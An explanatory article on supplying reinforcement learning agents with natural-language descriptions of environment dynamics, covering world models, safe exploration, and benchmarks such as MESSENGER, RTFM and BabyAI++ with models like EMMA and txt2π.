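# Describing environment dynamics in natural language to reduce supervision and unsafe exploration in reinforcement learning

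## What it means to describe an environment's dynamics in words

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent usually starts with no information about how its environment works and learns by acting in it over many trials, some of which go badly. Since about 2010, a fairly small number of researchers have also tried giving the agent a written description of the environment's dynamics. Dynamics here means the rules by which the environment changes when the agent acts, including which outcomes bring reward or end the episode. A description might be "the floor is slippery" or "the guard dog chases anyone who comes near."

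### States, actions and models

At each step, the agent observes the state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s' and returns a number, the reward r. An episode is one run of this loop, from a starting state until the agent wins, loses or runs out of time. Researchers usually formalise this as a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli et al., 2019) writes as the tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S and A are the sets of possible states and actions. The transition function T(s'|s,a) gives the probability of arriving in s' after taking action a in state s. R assigns the rewards, and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Markov assumption is that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

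The agent's policy, π(a|s), is its rule for choosing actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. If the agent had T and R from the start, it could compute this policy. It normally has neither, so it must learn from experience, and Luketina and colleagues put the usual requirement at millions or billions of interactions.

A model-free agent uses that experience to adjust its policy directly, making actions that led to high reward more likely without building an explicit estimate of T. A model-based agent first fits a world model, which predicts the next state and reward, and then tries out actions in that model instead of in the environment. A sentence about slippery floors describes the dynamics a world model predicts, so a model-based agent can use it to inform those predictions. A model-free agent can also take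 the sentence as input, but it has to learn to map the text directly to actions.

One common way to use a world model is Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current state, the program simulates an action, then the environment's response, then another action, and so on along one branch of possible futures. It scores the state at the end of the branch and uses that score to update the average for each action on the branch. In later simulations, the program favours actions with high averages but also tries some it has rarely tried, so over many rounds it spends most of its simulations on promising branches. The agent then takes the best first action in the real environment and searches again from the new state. The search can be no better than its model, and it takes time before every action.

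### What trial and error costs

An agent that learns from experience must explore, which means taking actions that look worse than the best one it knows but may teach it something. Exploration is unsafe when the agent's actions cause harm while it is still learning their effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a bad action in an Atari game at worst lowers the score, whereas a robot helicopter can fly into the ground. Common exploration methods ignore this danger. Epsilon-greedy exploration occasionally picks a random action, and R-max treats anything the agent has not tried as if it were good. The paper gives the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers, where even a little prior knowledge is enough to tell that the book is safer.

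Ten years later, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge that keeps reinforcement learning out of real-world use. (Their own remedy involves no language. The agent keeps a finite set of sampled guesses at the dynamics and has to respect its safety constraints under all of them at once.)

People can reduce some of the danger by demonstrating the task, correcting the agent, labelling outcomes or designing a reward that penalises accidents. These are all forms of supervision, which is whatever people must supply for an agent to learn, and people can never supply enough of it. An agent may explore too much or too fast for a person to check its actions, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that engineers are unlikely to be able to hard-code a defence against every possible failure of an agent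 that runs a power grid.

Writing a description is also supervision, because someone has to know how the environment behaves and put it into words. The description is worthwhile only if writing it takes less effort than the trials or teaching it replaces.

### Instructions, descriptions, constraints and feedback

People address agents in words for several purposes, and the differences between them matter a good deal for safety.

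An instruction specifies what to do, as in "Go to the door." *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) defines an instruction as a partial policy, meaning that it fixes the action in some states and leaves the others open.

A description of an environment's dynamics does not specify which action the agent should take. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, imagine a cargo-handling robot whose operator mentions that the floor is slippery, so pushed objects slide faster than usual. The operator's remark gives information about the transition function T. The robot still has to work out how to respond, perhaps by pushing more gently or stopping sooner, and the right response will vary with the task.

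A textual constraint, such as "do not walk on water", rules out actions or states and otherwise leaves the agent free. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) treat each such sentence x as specifying a cost function C(s,a,x) that is separate from the reward. They look for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays under a threshold, which also depends on the sentence. An agent can obey the constraint perfectly without being able to predict what would happen if it walked on water.

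Feedback on behaviour comes after the agent has acted. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4". Such feedback is the weakest of the four for avoiding harm, since someone has to see a mistake before they can comment on it.

The distinction between descriptions and constraints is not sharp. One of the constraints that crowd workers wrote for Yang and colleagues, "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them", is phrased as a description but serves as a prohibition. Luketina and colleagues contrast "avoid the scorpion", which constrains the policy, with "scorpions are fast", which informs the agent about the transition function. An agent that is told scorpions are fast and has some reason to dislike them could infer that it should avoid them. It could also work out how far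 away to stay, or that trying to outrun one is a bad plan.

Sumers and colleagues formally compared instructions with descriptions in a simpler problem. They simulated a speaker who helps a listener choose among mushrooms, either by naming one to pick (an instruction) or by giving the value of a feature, such as "blue is worth −2" (a description). When the listener made a single choice in front of the speaker, instructions were best and reached the maximum average reward of 1.75. As the number of later, unsupervised choices grew, descriptions overtook instructions. The descriptions covered only rewards, because each choice was a one-step problem with no transitions to describe.

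Language in reinforcement learning rarely describes transitions. Luketina and colleagues found only a handful of papers that learned from unstructured, descriptive text, but a large literature on following instructions. Seven years later, Tayal and colleagues divided the language that defines a task into goals, states, actions and rewards, with no category for the transition function.

### From soccer advice to game manuals

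The idea of talking to a learner is older than deep learning. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, let an observer watch an agent and make suggestions in a simple programming language. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted to use suggestions in English. They tested their approach on keepaway, a part of the RoboCup simulated soccer competition, with three players trying to keep the ball from two opponents. They built a parser to turn English into the competition's formal coaching language, and it translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly. The learning experiments did not use the parser; the researchers wrote the formal rules by hand. Whenever a rule applied, it raised or lowered the value of an action by 2.0, and the learner could cancel bad advice by adjusting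 its own estimates. Three of the four rules improved play, among them "hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres"; a rule against passing along the edge of the field gave no consistent benefit. All four were conditional instructions. The edge rule was based on a fact about the dynamics, that noise in the simulator often carries such passes out of bounds, but the researchers gave the agent only the rule. Later work moved towards giving agents the facts. S. R. K. Branavan and colleagues built an agent for the strategy game Civilization II that consulted the game's manual. In 2018 Karthik Narasimhan and colleagues attached phrases such as "randomly moving enemy" to the things in a small two-dimensional game, and in 2020 Victor Zhong and colleagues generated short manuals from templates for a game they named RTFM. Both gave the agent the link between words and the things they described.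 Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, did not provide that link.

### A family of environments, each with a manual

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Guided World Models*, give the setting a clean formal statement. They consider a family of environments E(v) that share the same underlying mechanics and differ in a vector of parameters v. The dynamics take the form

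M(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁ | hₜ, v),

where hₜ is the history of states, actions, rewards and end signals up to time t, and d marks whether the episode has ended. M therefore covers the transition function and the reward function together. Each environment comes with a manual ℓ = (l₁, …, l_N), a list of sentences that describe v. The learner has the manual and never sees v itself. It can learn a policy that takes the manual as an extra input, π(a|s,ℓ), or it can learn a world model that predicts the next state, reward and end signal from hₜ and ℓ.

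In the environments that Zhang and colleagues study, v is a list of C × K values, covering K attributes for each of C entities. Each sentence of the manual gives all the attributes of one entity. The attributes are independent, so a mage can chase or flee and still be a mage. They are also local, so how the mage moves does not affect how the dog moves. This structure makes it possible to test for compositional generalisation, which is the ability to handle new combinations of properties that were each familiar from training. For example, a learner that has only seen the mage chase the player, but has seen other entities flee, should be able to read about a fleeing mage and predict what it will do.

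None of this works without grounding, which means linking words to the things, movements and events they refer to. Hanjie and colleagues make the difficulty explicit by defining a map from each sentence to the entity it describes and withholding it from the agent.

### MESSENGER

Hanjie and colleagues built the game MESSENGER for this purpose. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10 by 10 grid, or stays where it is, and interacts with an entity by sharing a cell with it. (Nguyen and Lee noticed that in the released code, collisions can also happen between different cells.) Stage two, the version that Zhang and colleagues adapted, has three entities, one for each role: one carries the message, one is the goal and one is the enemy. The agent must pick up the message, which earns 0.5 points, and bring it to the goal, which earns 1 more. If it touches the enemy or reaches the goal without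 the message, it loses 1 point and the game ends.

Every entity also has one of twelve identities (plane, mage, orb and so on) and one of three movement patterns: it chases the agent, flees from it or stands still. A manual for one game, adapted from the example in Zhang and colleagues, could read:

- The ferry that keeps coming towards you is a dangerous enemy.
- The plane running away from you is carrying the secret papers.
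- The researcher stands still and is the goal you need.

With three entities and three attributes each, v has nine components. If the identities all differ, there are 12 × 11 × 10 ways to fill the roles and 27 ways to assign the movements, or 35,640 possible games. Hanjie and colleagues count games by which entity has which role, and use 44 for training and 32 others for testing. No entity is the goal in both a training game and a test game, and none is the message in both. Paid crowd workers wrote the 5,316 descriptions, using "jet" and "airliner" for the plane and making occasional typos. The plane appears on the grid as a symbol with no name, so the agent has to learn which symbol these words refer to.

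Stage three is harder. It adds two enemies that share the names and symbols of the message carrier and the goal, so the agent can tell them apart only by how they move. For example, the fleeing mage may be the goal while the chasing mage is an enemy. The manual also contains a sentence about something that is not on the board.

A MESSENGER manual doesn't mention points, the need to get the message before reaching the goal, or the fact that collisions end the game. These rules are the same in every game, and the agent learns them by playing training games and losing many of them. At best, the manual reduces the number of trials the agent needs in a new game, after earlier trials have taught it what "enemy" means.

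An agent needs the manual in a new game, because two games can look identical on the grid but give the entities different roles. Watching how the entities move is not enough, since a chaser may be the enemy or the goal. Suppose that the roles are assigned at random and that the agent is nimble enough to reach any entity while dodging the rest. Without the manual, it touches the message first in one game out of three, and otherwise it loses. If it survives, it has an even chance of reaching the goal or the enemy next. It therefore wins one game in six and scores −0.5 on average. It would do better to avoid every entity and score 0, while an equally nimble agent that understood the manual would score 1.5 every time. The agent also learns little from a loss, because touching the enemy and touching the goal before the message both lose one point, and the next game may reassign the roles. Real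 agents are less nimble. Hanjie and colleagues report that an agent making random moves wins 2.1% of stage-two games, against 98% for expert human players.

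## Why a description could replace trials and human teaching

Hanjie and colleagues built MESSENGER so that an agent could not do well without the manual. In other environments, an agent can usually work out the dynamics on its own with enough attempts. The case for giving it a description therefore depends on how slow or harmful those attempts would be, or how much work it would take people to teach the agent instead.

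### Rare hazards

A description can save many trials when a hazard is rare. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1% chance of falling on each trip down a ramp, independent of its other trips. The chance that it completes n trips without falling is 0.99ⁿ. To be 95% likely to have fallen at least once, it needs 1 − 0.99ⁿ = 0.95, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 whole trips. It will fall about three times on average over those trips. For any small probability p, the number of trips needed is about 3/p, so a fall that happens once in 10,000 trips takes about 30,000 trips to find. Someone who knows the ramp could instead tell the robot "you can slip on this ramp", and it would learn of the hazard without making any trips.

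A single fall isn't enough for a robot to learn why it fell, because many things might have caused it, such as the robot's speed, its load or the rain that morning. A sentence describing how the environment works points to the cause.

All this assumes that the sentence is true and that the robot understands it and acts on it sensibly. Somebody must first have found out about the ramp, perhaps by having an accident there. A description can then spare many robots the same accident, but it can't help with a hazard that nobody knows about. A false warning is also hard to correct, because a robot that avoids the ramp collects no evidence that the ramp is safe.

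To act sensibly, the robot needs more information than the sentence contains. Suppose it loses 1 point by taking a detour. If it loses 50 points for a fall, it loses an average of 0.5 points per trip on the ramp and should keep using it. If it loses 500 points for a fall, the average is 5 points and it should take the detour. The robot needs to know the 1% chance of a fall to make this choice, and people often leave such numbers out. Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum give the example "Mosquitoes carry malaria" in *How many observations is one generic worth?* English speakers accept the sentence as true, although the vast majority of mosquitoes don't carry the disease.

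Tessler and colleagues measured how much people learn from general sentences like this. They told online participants that "Feps have white wings" (a fep is an invented bird), or showed them between one and four feps, and then asked how likely the next fep was to have white wings. Participants learned about as much from the sentence as from two or three examples that a scientist had deliberately pointed out. That is far fewer than 299, but the participants were shown their examples, whereas the robot spends nearly all its trips waiting for one to turn up. For a rare hazard, the sentence mostly saves the robot that search. For something that happens on every trip, it might save only two or three trips, which hardly justifies writing it.

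Reading a manual can spare people some trial and error. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people who had never played Frostbite, an Atari game with ice floes, birds and fish. In their first episode, people who knew only the controls averaged 356 points, those who had read the game's original manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched 86 seconds of competent play averaged 1,144. The researchers estimated that reading or watching gave people a head start of about five minutes of play. The manual's lead over the video is uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Blurring the birds and fish into anonymous blobs for another group made no significant difference. Knowing about real birds helps little in Frostbite, where birds push the player around, but a manual can explain what the game's birds do.

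Five minutes isn't much, but the learning program that the researchers used for comparison had trained for between 46 and 920 hours. It could have saved far more time if it had been able to read the manual.

### One change, many tasks

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model-based agent needs less new data when the dynamics change. Suppose an agent has a separate policy for each of m tasks in one building, and someone waxes the floor. A model-free agent learned each policy directly from experience of its task, so it has to collect new data for all m tasks. A model-based agent derives its policies from one shared world model. It needs only enough data to correct that model, from any task or from none in particular, and can then re-optimise every policy in simulation, so the amount of real experience it needs doesn't grow with m. If the world model also accepts descriptions, someone can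 tell the agent that the floor is slippery, and it may not need any new data.

Without language, an agent may have to skid or crash to learn that its environment has changed. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) trained a model-based agent that took no language input to drive in simulation for 10 million steps, then moved it to a real one-tenth-scale car. The car drove jerkily, got too close to the walls and crashed. Its driving took about 10,000 further steps, or eight minutes, to stabilise, and its reward took roughly 40,000 to return to the level reached in simulation. The researchers then put socks on the rear wheels. The car sometimes spun out on corners, and its reward fell by about 20%, before the agent settled on driving slightly slower.

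If adjusting one policy or one world model takes 10,000 real steps, a model-free agent that adjusts a policy for each of 20 tasks needs 200,000 steps, or nearly three hours at the car's 20 steps per second. A model-based agent adjusts one world model for all 20 tasks, so it needs 10,000 steps, or a little over eight minutes. An agent whose world model correctly interprets the sentence needs none. Sharing the model therefore saves 190,000 steps, and language saves the last 10,000. The language still matters for safety, because a car can crash many times in eight minutes.

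The model-based agent must still re-optimise its policies. If each one takes a million simulated steps, 20 policies take 20 million, so computing time grows with the number of tasks. Simulated steps cannot injure anyone, but the policies are limited by how accurately the model predicts the effects of slippery floors.

The same arithmetic applies to human teaching. If a person corrects each policy with 10 new demonstrations, 20 tasks take 200. The person could instead make one remark about the floor, then do some extra teaching on whichever tasks still go badly.

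The factor of m is an upper limit, though. Some model-free methods can learn about several tasks from the same data if the agent stores its experience and can work out what reward each task would have given. A single policy could also take both the task and the description as inputs, so one sentence would affect the agent's behavior on every task without any world model. Zhang and colleagues only hypothesize that changing a shared component will be more efficient than this. Their argument also depends on a decent world model, and according to *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026), complexity and uncertainty have kept model-based methods out of practical use in open-ended tasks.

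Even with a good model, an agent may not update its policy when the model changes. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) tested this in environments with two exits. At first, one exit gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2, so the agent should head for the first from most places. Then the first exit's reward drops to 1, and the agent gets new experience only near that exit. An agent that makes full use of its model should now head for the other exit from everywhere else, including places it hasn't revisited. Two well-known model-based agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, adapted poorly. In a simple grid version, three model-based learners did about equally well before the change, but only one adapted. One of the others updated its estimates only for its current state, so its estimates for the rest of the grid went out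 of date. It mostly moved back and forth and received no reward.

The test deliberately isolates one ability. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) stresses that the test is an analytical tool and not a benchmark. The test changes a reward, whereas a waxed floor changes the transitions. But an agent told about a waxed floor is in much the same position, since it has new information and hasn't revisited anything. Domberg and Schildbach's car had an easier task because it kept driving and gathered fresh data wherever it went.

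### Instructions, descriptions and autonomy

A person could skip the world model and simply tell the agent what to do. Sumers and colleagues, whose mushroom simulations favoured instructions for a single choice and descriptions for many, worked out why the balance shifts. Their model is a contextual bandit, which means that the listener repeatedly faces a set of options, picks one and receives a reward, and its picks don't affect what it faces next. The reward for picking mushroom a is

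R(a, w) = wᵀφ(a),

where φ(a) records which features the mushroom has and w gives the value of each feature. The speaker knows w and the listener doesn't. The horizon H is the number of picks that the listener will make after hearing one utterance u, and it serves as the measure of autonomy. The speaker rates each utterance by

U(u) = (1/H) U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) U_future(u).

U_present is the reward the listener can expect from the patch of mushrooms in front of the speaker and listener, and U_future is the average reward it can expect over patches it might visit later. Only the present patch counts when H is 1, and it has a weight of a quarter when H is 4. An instruction such as "Take the spotted red one" doesn't help on a patch without a spotted red mushroom, so the listener picks at random there. Telling the listener the value of a colour helps on any patch where that colour grows.

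The researchers then recruited 119 people to play the speaker and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists, who would each visit one, two or four patches, by choosing one utterance per tourist from drop-down menus. Of the resulting 2,772 utterances, 1,569 were descriptions. As the model predicts, participants favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the rest.

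Sumers and colleagues also measured how much trial and error an utterance saved. They gave each utterance to a simulated learner, which then made 25 picks, and added up its regret, the reward it lost by not always choosing the best mushroom. The learner lost 12.14 points without advice, 10.23 if it took the utterance literally, and 9.42 if it also knew the horizon and reasoned about why the speaker had chosen those words. One utterance therefore removed 16% to 22% of the loss, which is useful but leaves most of the learning to do. In a related analysis, reasoning about the speaker's motives helped a lot with instructions but slightly hurt with descriptions, which participants nearly always chose truthfully.

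Sumers and colleagues studied a listener who already knew what every word meant, and they left descriptions of transitions to later work. The pattern may well hold for transitions too, since a fact about a slippery floor, like the value of a colour, remains true when the task changes. But a listener can immediately use the fact that blue is worth −2, while using the fact that the floor is slippery requires planning several steps ahead. An agent that plans badly might do better with an instruction.

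### Words and demonstrations

People can also teach by demonstration. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) compared teaching by language and by demonstration using pairs of neural networks. The teacher network receives the value of every colour and shape, and the student has to pick the best of three objects. Some teachers send a message of ten symbols, whose meanings the pair develops during training. Others show the student two examples of good choices. After 128,000 training games, the researchers tested each pair on value assignments it hadn't seen.

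Demonstrations worked better than messages when there were three colours and three shapes. As the number of each rose to six, the students that received messages continued to do well, while those that watched demonstrations got worse. With three colours and three shapes, there are 84 possible sets of three objects, so a student can learn a lot from two well-chosen examples. With six of each, there are 7,140 sets, but the number of facts like "red is good" only rises from six to twelve.

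Messages also worked better than demonstrations when the teacher knew less. Yu and colleagues trained some teachers on only 5% of the possible assignments. Students of these teachers did no better than chance with demonstrations, but well above chance with messages. This is encouraging for written descriptions, because the people who write them seldom know everything about an environment. However, the networks' messages were in a private code that is very different from English.

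In experiments with people, language also worked better than demonstrations on hard tasks. In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), 208 pairs played a game in which the teacher knew which coloured shapes were valuable and the learner had to collect them. Teachers who could write messages conveyed the rule better than those who could only demonstrate, and the gap widened as the rule became more complicated. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. Unlike in the experiment with networks, words did at least as well as demonstrations even for easy rules. A likely reason is that the people already shared a language, while the networks had to invent one.

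The advantage depended on teacher and learner seeing the same things. In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, Sumers, Ho and colleagues hid the colours and shapes from some teachers, who could then see only where the valuable objects were. Their written teaching became much worse, with messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", while demonstrations worked about as well as before. Someone describing a robot's surroundings could have the same trouble if the robot's sensors miss things the person sees or detect things the person can't.

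### The cost of learning to read

The main objection is that an agent may have to learn what the words mean through the same trial and error that the words should replace. Zhang and colleagues trained their world model on descriptions written by crowd workers and 100,000 recorded games, each played by one of five simple policies chosen at random. One policy moves straight toward the enemy, which kills the player. It produced about 20,000 of the games, and these helped the model learn what "enemy" means. This is harmless in a grid game, but collecting such data with a real robot could be dangerous.

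Suppose an agent needs L trials to learn to read, and each description then saves it s trials. Learning to read reduces the total number of trials only after about L/s new environments. If L is 100,000 and each description saves the 299 trips from the ramp example (counting a game and a trip as one trial each), the savings first exceed L at the 335th environment, and somebody has to write 335 descriptions to get there. For a robot that works in only one building, learning to read would take far more trials than it saved. For a family of games with tens of thousands of variations, it could save many more trials than it took, as long as the agent can also read descriptions of variations that it hasn't met. The Frostbite players had been reading for years before they opened the manual, so they didn't need extra trials to learn.

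Pretraining can do something similar for an agent. A language model has already learned English from ordinary text, without causing accidents, and the agent's designers can build on it. They may not have to write all the descriptions themselves either. *Read and Reap the Rewards* reports faster learning on Atari games with manuals that the games' developers had already published. But the agent must still connect the English words to the things in its environment, which can take a lot of experience. Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model, to encode the sentences, and still used all 100,000 games.

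## Policies that read a manual while they act

Zhang and colleagues used their 100,000 games to train a world model. An older approach gives the text directly to the policy, π(a|s,ℓ), and trains the agent on reward, so the agent has to learn what the words mean and how to act on them at the same time. The systems in this section, which date from 2017 to 2023, are small networks that learned much of their reading ability by training in a game, so their scores are poor evidence of how well a current language model would use the same manuals.

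### Carrying words into a new game

Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017), in *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether an agent that had mastered one game could use descriptions to learn another faster. The games took place on a 16 by 16 grid. In Freeway the player crosses a road full of cars, and in Bomberman and Boulderchase the player looks for an exit while avoiding enemies. The researchers designed a fourth game, Friends & Enemies, which draws four entities at a time from a pool of twenty, some friendly and some hostile. Crowd workers watched videos of play and described what each entity did, as in "Red scorpion that moves up and down". Fewer than 3% of their sentences were instructions to the player.

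The researchers attached each sentence to its entity, so the agent never had to work out which symbol a sentence described. For each occupied cell, the agent received two vectors side by side, one learned for the entity's symbol and one computed from its sentence. Symbols in a new game are unfamiliar, so their vectors start out random. The sentence vectors can be useful at once, because the description of a spider that moves about in one game is similar to that of a scorpion that moves about in another.

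To turn descriptions into actions, the agent had a built-in planner based on value iteration. If an agent knows T and R, it can find the value V of every state by repeating two steps:

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a,ℓ) [R(s',ℓ) + γV(s')], summed over all s'

V(s) = the highest Q(s,a) over all actions a

Each repetition of value iteration carries information about rewards one step further back. This agent had no access to T or R, so the researchers used a value iteration network, which replaces both with learned functions of each cell and its neighbours. One or three repetitions worked best. Because so few repetitions cover only a short distance, the researchers added the output of an ordinary model-free network to the planner's. In one demonstration with an entity absent from training, the trained planner assigned higher values to the surrounding cells if the text described the entity as friendly and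 lower values if it described it as hostile, before the agent had touched anything.

The fairest test of the text compares this agent with one that had the same planner and earlier training but no descriptions. Over the first 50,000 steps of Boulderchase, after training on Bomberman, the agent with text averaged 5.37 points and the one without averaged 3.77. In a faster version of Friends & Enemies, the scores were 0.70 with text and 0.12 without. In Freeway they were −0.01 and −0.32, although the score without text varied so much between runs that this gap is uncertain. The text reduced the number of trials needed early on, but its advantage had gone by the end of training, when the scores were 12.08 with text and 12.22 without in Boulderchase, and 0.85 for both agents in Freeway.

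The benefit of adding text also depended on the planner. With a plain model-free network, text lowered the early score in Boulderchase from 3.77 to 3.44 and made little difference in Freeway. The agent still took a random action one time in ten while learning the new game, regardless of any dangers the descriptions mentioned.

### Read to Fight Monsters

In those games the text was helpful but optional. In *RTFM* (Read to Fight Monsters), Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019) built a game that an agent can't win reliably without reading. For every episode, a program generates new rules, a document that states them, and a goal.

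Suppose the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. According to the document, goblins, jaguars and lynxes belong to that team, and fanatical and shimmering weapons beat fire monsters. The grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. The agent has to find the team's members in the document, notice that the only one present is a fire goblin, look up what beats fire, and pick up the sword before attacking. It scores 1 for beating the goblin and −1 if it fights with the wrong weapon or fights the bat. In harder versions the monsters also move, heading toward the agent 60% of the time.

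Training and test games share no assignment of monsters, teams, elements and weapon types. Matching words to things is still easy, because the goblin's cell contains the word "goblin", the same word the document uses.

Zhong and colleagues designed a network called txt2π for this game. It builds on an earlier technique, feature-wise linear modulation or FiLM, in which the text adjusts how the network processes an image. If F stands for the features of the grid, FiLM computes

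ReLU((1 + g) ∗ F + b),

where the network derives the scale g and the shift b from the text, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A large g for some feature makes the cells that have it stand out. In txt2π the adjustment also runs the other way, with the grid scaling and shifting the features of the text, and each layer adds the two results together. There are five such layers. Before each one, the network weights the words of the document again by their relevance to what the previous layer found on the grid. This gives it a way to follow a chain of references: a layer that has picked out the fire goblin can direct the next reading towards the sentence about fire.

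On the simplest version, a 6 by 6 grid with monsters that stand still, txt2π won 83% of games with unseen rules, compared with 49% for a FiLM network and 25% for an ordinary convolutional network. The two lower scores are close to guessing, since an agent that knows which monster to fight but picks up a weapon at random wins half the time, and one that guesses both wins a quarter. Versions of txt2π with any one of three components removed also stayed near 49%, and the researchers saw them picking up random weapons.

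After 100 million frames of training directly on the hardest 6 by 6 version of the game, txt2π won only 23% of games. A curriculum instead started with 100 million frames on the simplest version and added 50 million after each of three changes: moving monsters, several monsters to a team, and more varied wording. The win rate then reached 65%, though some of the improvement may come from training for two and a half times as long. It was 55% on unseen rules, and 43% for agents whose last stage used a 10 by 10 grid. The paper reports that human players can solve the game consistently.

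### Warnings about the floor

*BabyAI++* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the problem of unsafe exploration. It scatters coloured tiles over an 8 by 8 grid and gives the agent sentences linking each colour to an effect. Some tiles are slippery or sticky, some reverse the agent's movements, and a trap ends the episode with no reward. The effect of each colour changes from one episode to the next. The researchers withheld some pairs of colour and effect during training, but these pairs could appear in the test games.

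On the easy task of going to a red ball, an agent that saw the grid but no descriptions succeeded in 93.7% of test games. A FiLM agent that also received the descriptions succeeded in 98.6% of training games but only 85.5% of test games. The researchers suspect that it had memorised whole sentences instead of learning what the words meant.

A network that uses attention to decide which sentence belongs to which tile did better. On the easy task it made no real difference, succeeding in 94.2% of test games. On a harder task, placing one object next to another, it succeeded in 68.3%, against 52.1% without descriptions and 50.8% for FiLM. The descriptions helped, but nearly a third of the games still ended in failure after 50 million training steps. Traps and timeouts both count as failures, so the success rate doesn't show how many accidents the descriptions prevented.

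### Matching a sentence to a symbol

A coloured tile is fairly easy to match to the word for its colour, but in MESSENGER, the game of messages, goals and enemies, nothing on the grid shows that a symbol is a "plane". Hanjie and colleagues built a network called EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention) to learn from reward which words refer to which symbols.

EMMA first passes each sentence through BERT, the pretrained language model, whose parameters stay fixed. From the results it computes two vectors for sentence i. The key kᵢ serves to identify what the sentence is about, and in training it comes to depend mostly on words such as "mage" or "plane". The value vᵢ comes to depend mostly on words about roles, such as "enemy". Each entity e on the grid has a query qₑ, a vector learned for its symbol. The network compares the query with every key and turns the results into weights that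 add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(qₑ·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₑ·kⱼ/√d)

xₑ = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Here d is the length of the vectors, 256. The entity's representation xₑ is a weighted average of the values.

In the first section's manual, the ferry approaches and is the enemy, the plane flees with the message, and the researcher stands still and is the goal. With invented numbers, the scaled comparison qₑ·kᵢ/√d for the plane's symbol might be 0 for the ferry sentence, 4 for the plane sentence and 1 for the researcher sentence. The exponentials are then 1, 54.6 and 2.7, so the weights are 1.7%, 93.6% and 4.7%. EMMA puts the resulting vector in the plane's cell, where it stands for something like "runs away, has the message". The rest of the network never receives the plane's symbol, so it needs only one way of dealing with message carriers, which should work for any entity that a manual gives that role.

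At the start of training, the queries and keys match at random, so the agent may treat an enemy as the message carrier. When it loses, training adjusts the vectors along with the rest of the model. Hanjie and colleagues designed the games so that some matches could be learned only through this trial and error. In a quarter of training episodes, the entities come from trios that always appear together, such as the mage, the orb and the sword. Their names always appear together too, so the agent can't work out which name belongs to which symbol by counting how often they occur together. EMMA had to learn what "mage" refers to by touching entities, including enemies. It won 95% of these games in stage two, while a comparison network that relied on such counts won 22%.

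In test games, where entities take on new roles, EMMA won 85% of the time in stages one and two and 10% in stage three. Stage one is a short exercise in which nothing moves and the agent only has to touch the right entity. EMMA trained on the stages in order, and when it started directly on stage two, it failed to learn even the training games. The network txt2π won 94% of stage-two training games but 0.3% of the test games, which is worse than moving at random. It had evidently learned which entities tend to play which roles, and the test games reverse that pattern.

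EMMA's failure in stage three follows from the formula, which can't distinguish entities that share a symbol but have different roles. Two mages have the same query and the same weights, so they get the same xₑ, which blends the sentences about both. Only the later layers, which receive the last three frames, could tell the mages apart by their movement, and they mostly didn't learn to. A version of EMMA given the correct matches by the researchers won 80% of stage-three test games, close to the 84% that expert human players won.

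EMMA handled new vocabulary well, winning 75% of stage-two test games when the manuals used synonyms that were not in its training manuals. It was much worse at deduction. When the researchers deleted one of the manual's three sentences at random, it won 33%, although a person could work out the missing role by elimination, since there are three entities and three roles.

### False associations

EMMA replaces symbols with text, but the agent can still learn to recognize an entity by name, because the sentence used to compute vᵢ contains the word "plane". If planes are never the goal in training, the agent can learn to rely on that. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks*. Their network computes a few vectors, called concepts, from each entity and the text, and the policy receives no other information about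 the entity. In RTFM, where an agent has to identify the enemy before it can tell which weapon is useful, later concepts can use information from earlier ones.

Peng and colleagues then added two penalties to the training objective. One applies to the mutual information between an entity e and its concept c,

I(e;c) = E[log p(e,c) / (p(e)p(c))],

which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Suppose that a game has only mages and planes, equally often. If mages are always enemies and planes always carry the message, the concept "enemy" gives away that the entity is a mage, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If each is an enemy half the time, it is zero. The other penalty limits how much information the concepts keep from the text, so that details of wording survive only if they help the agent earn reward.

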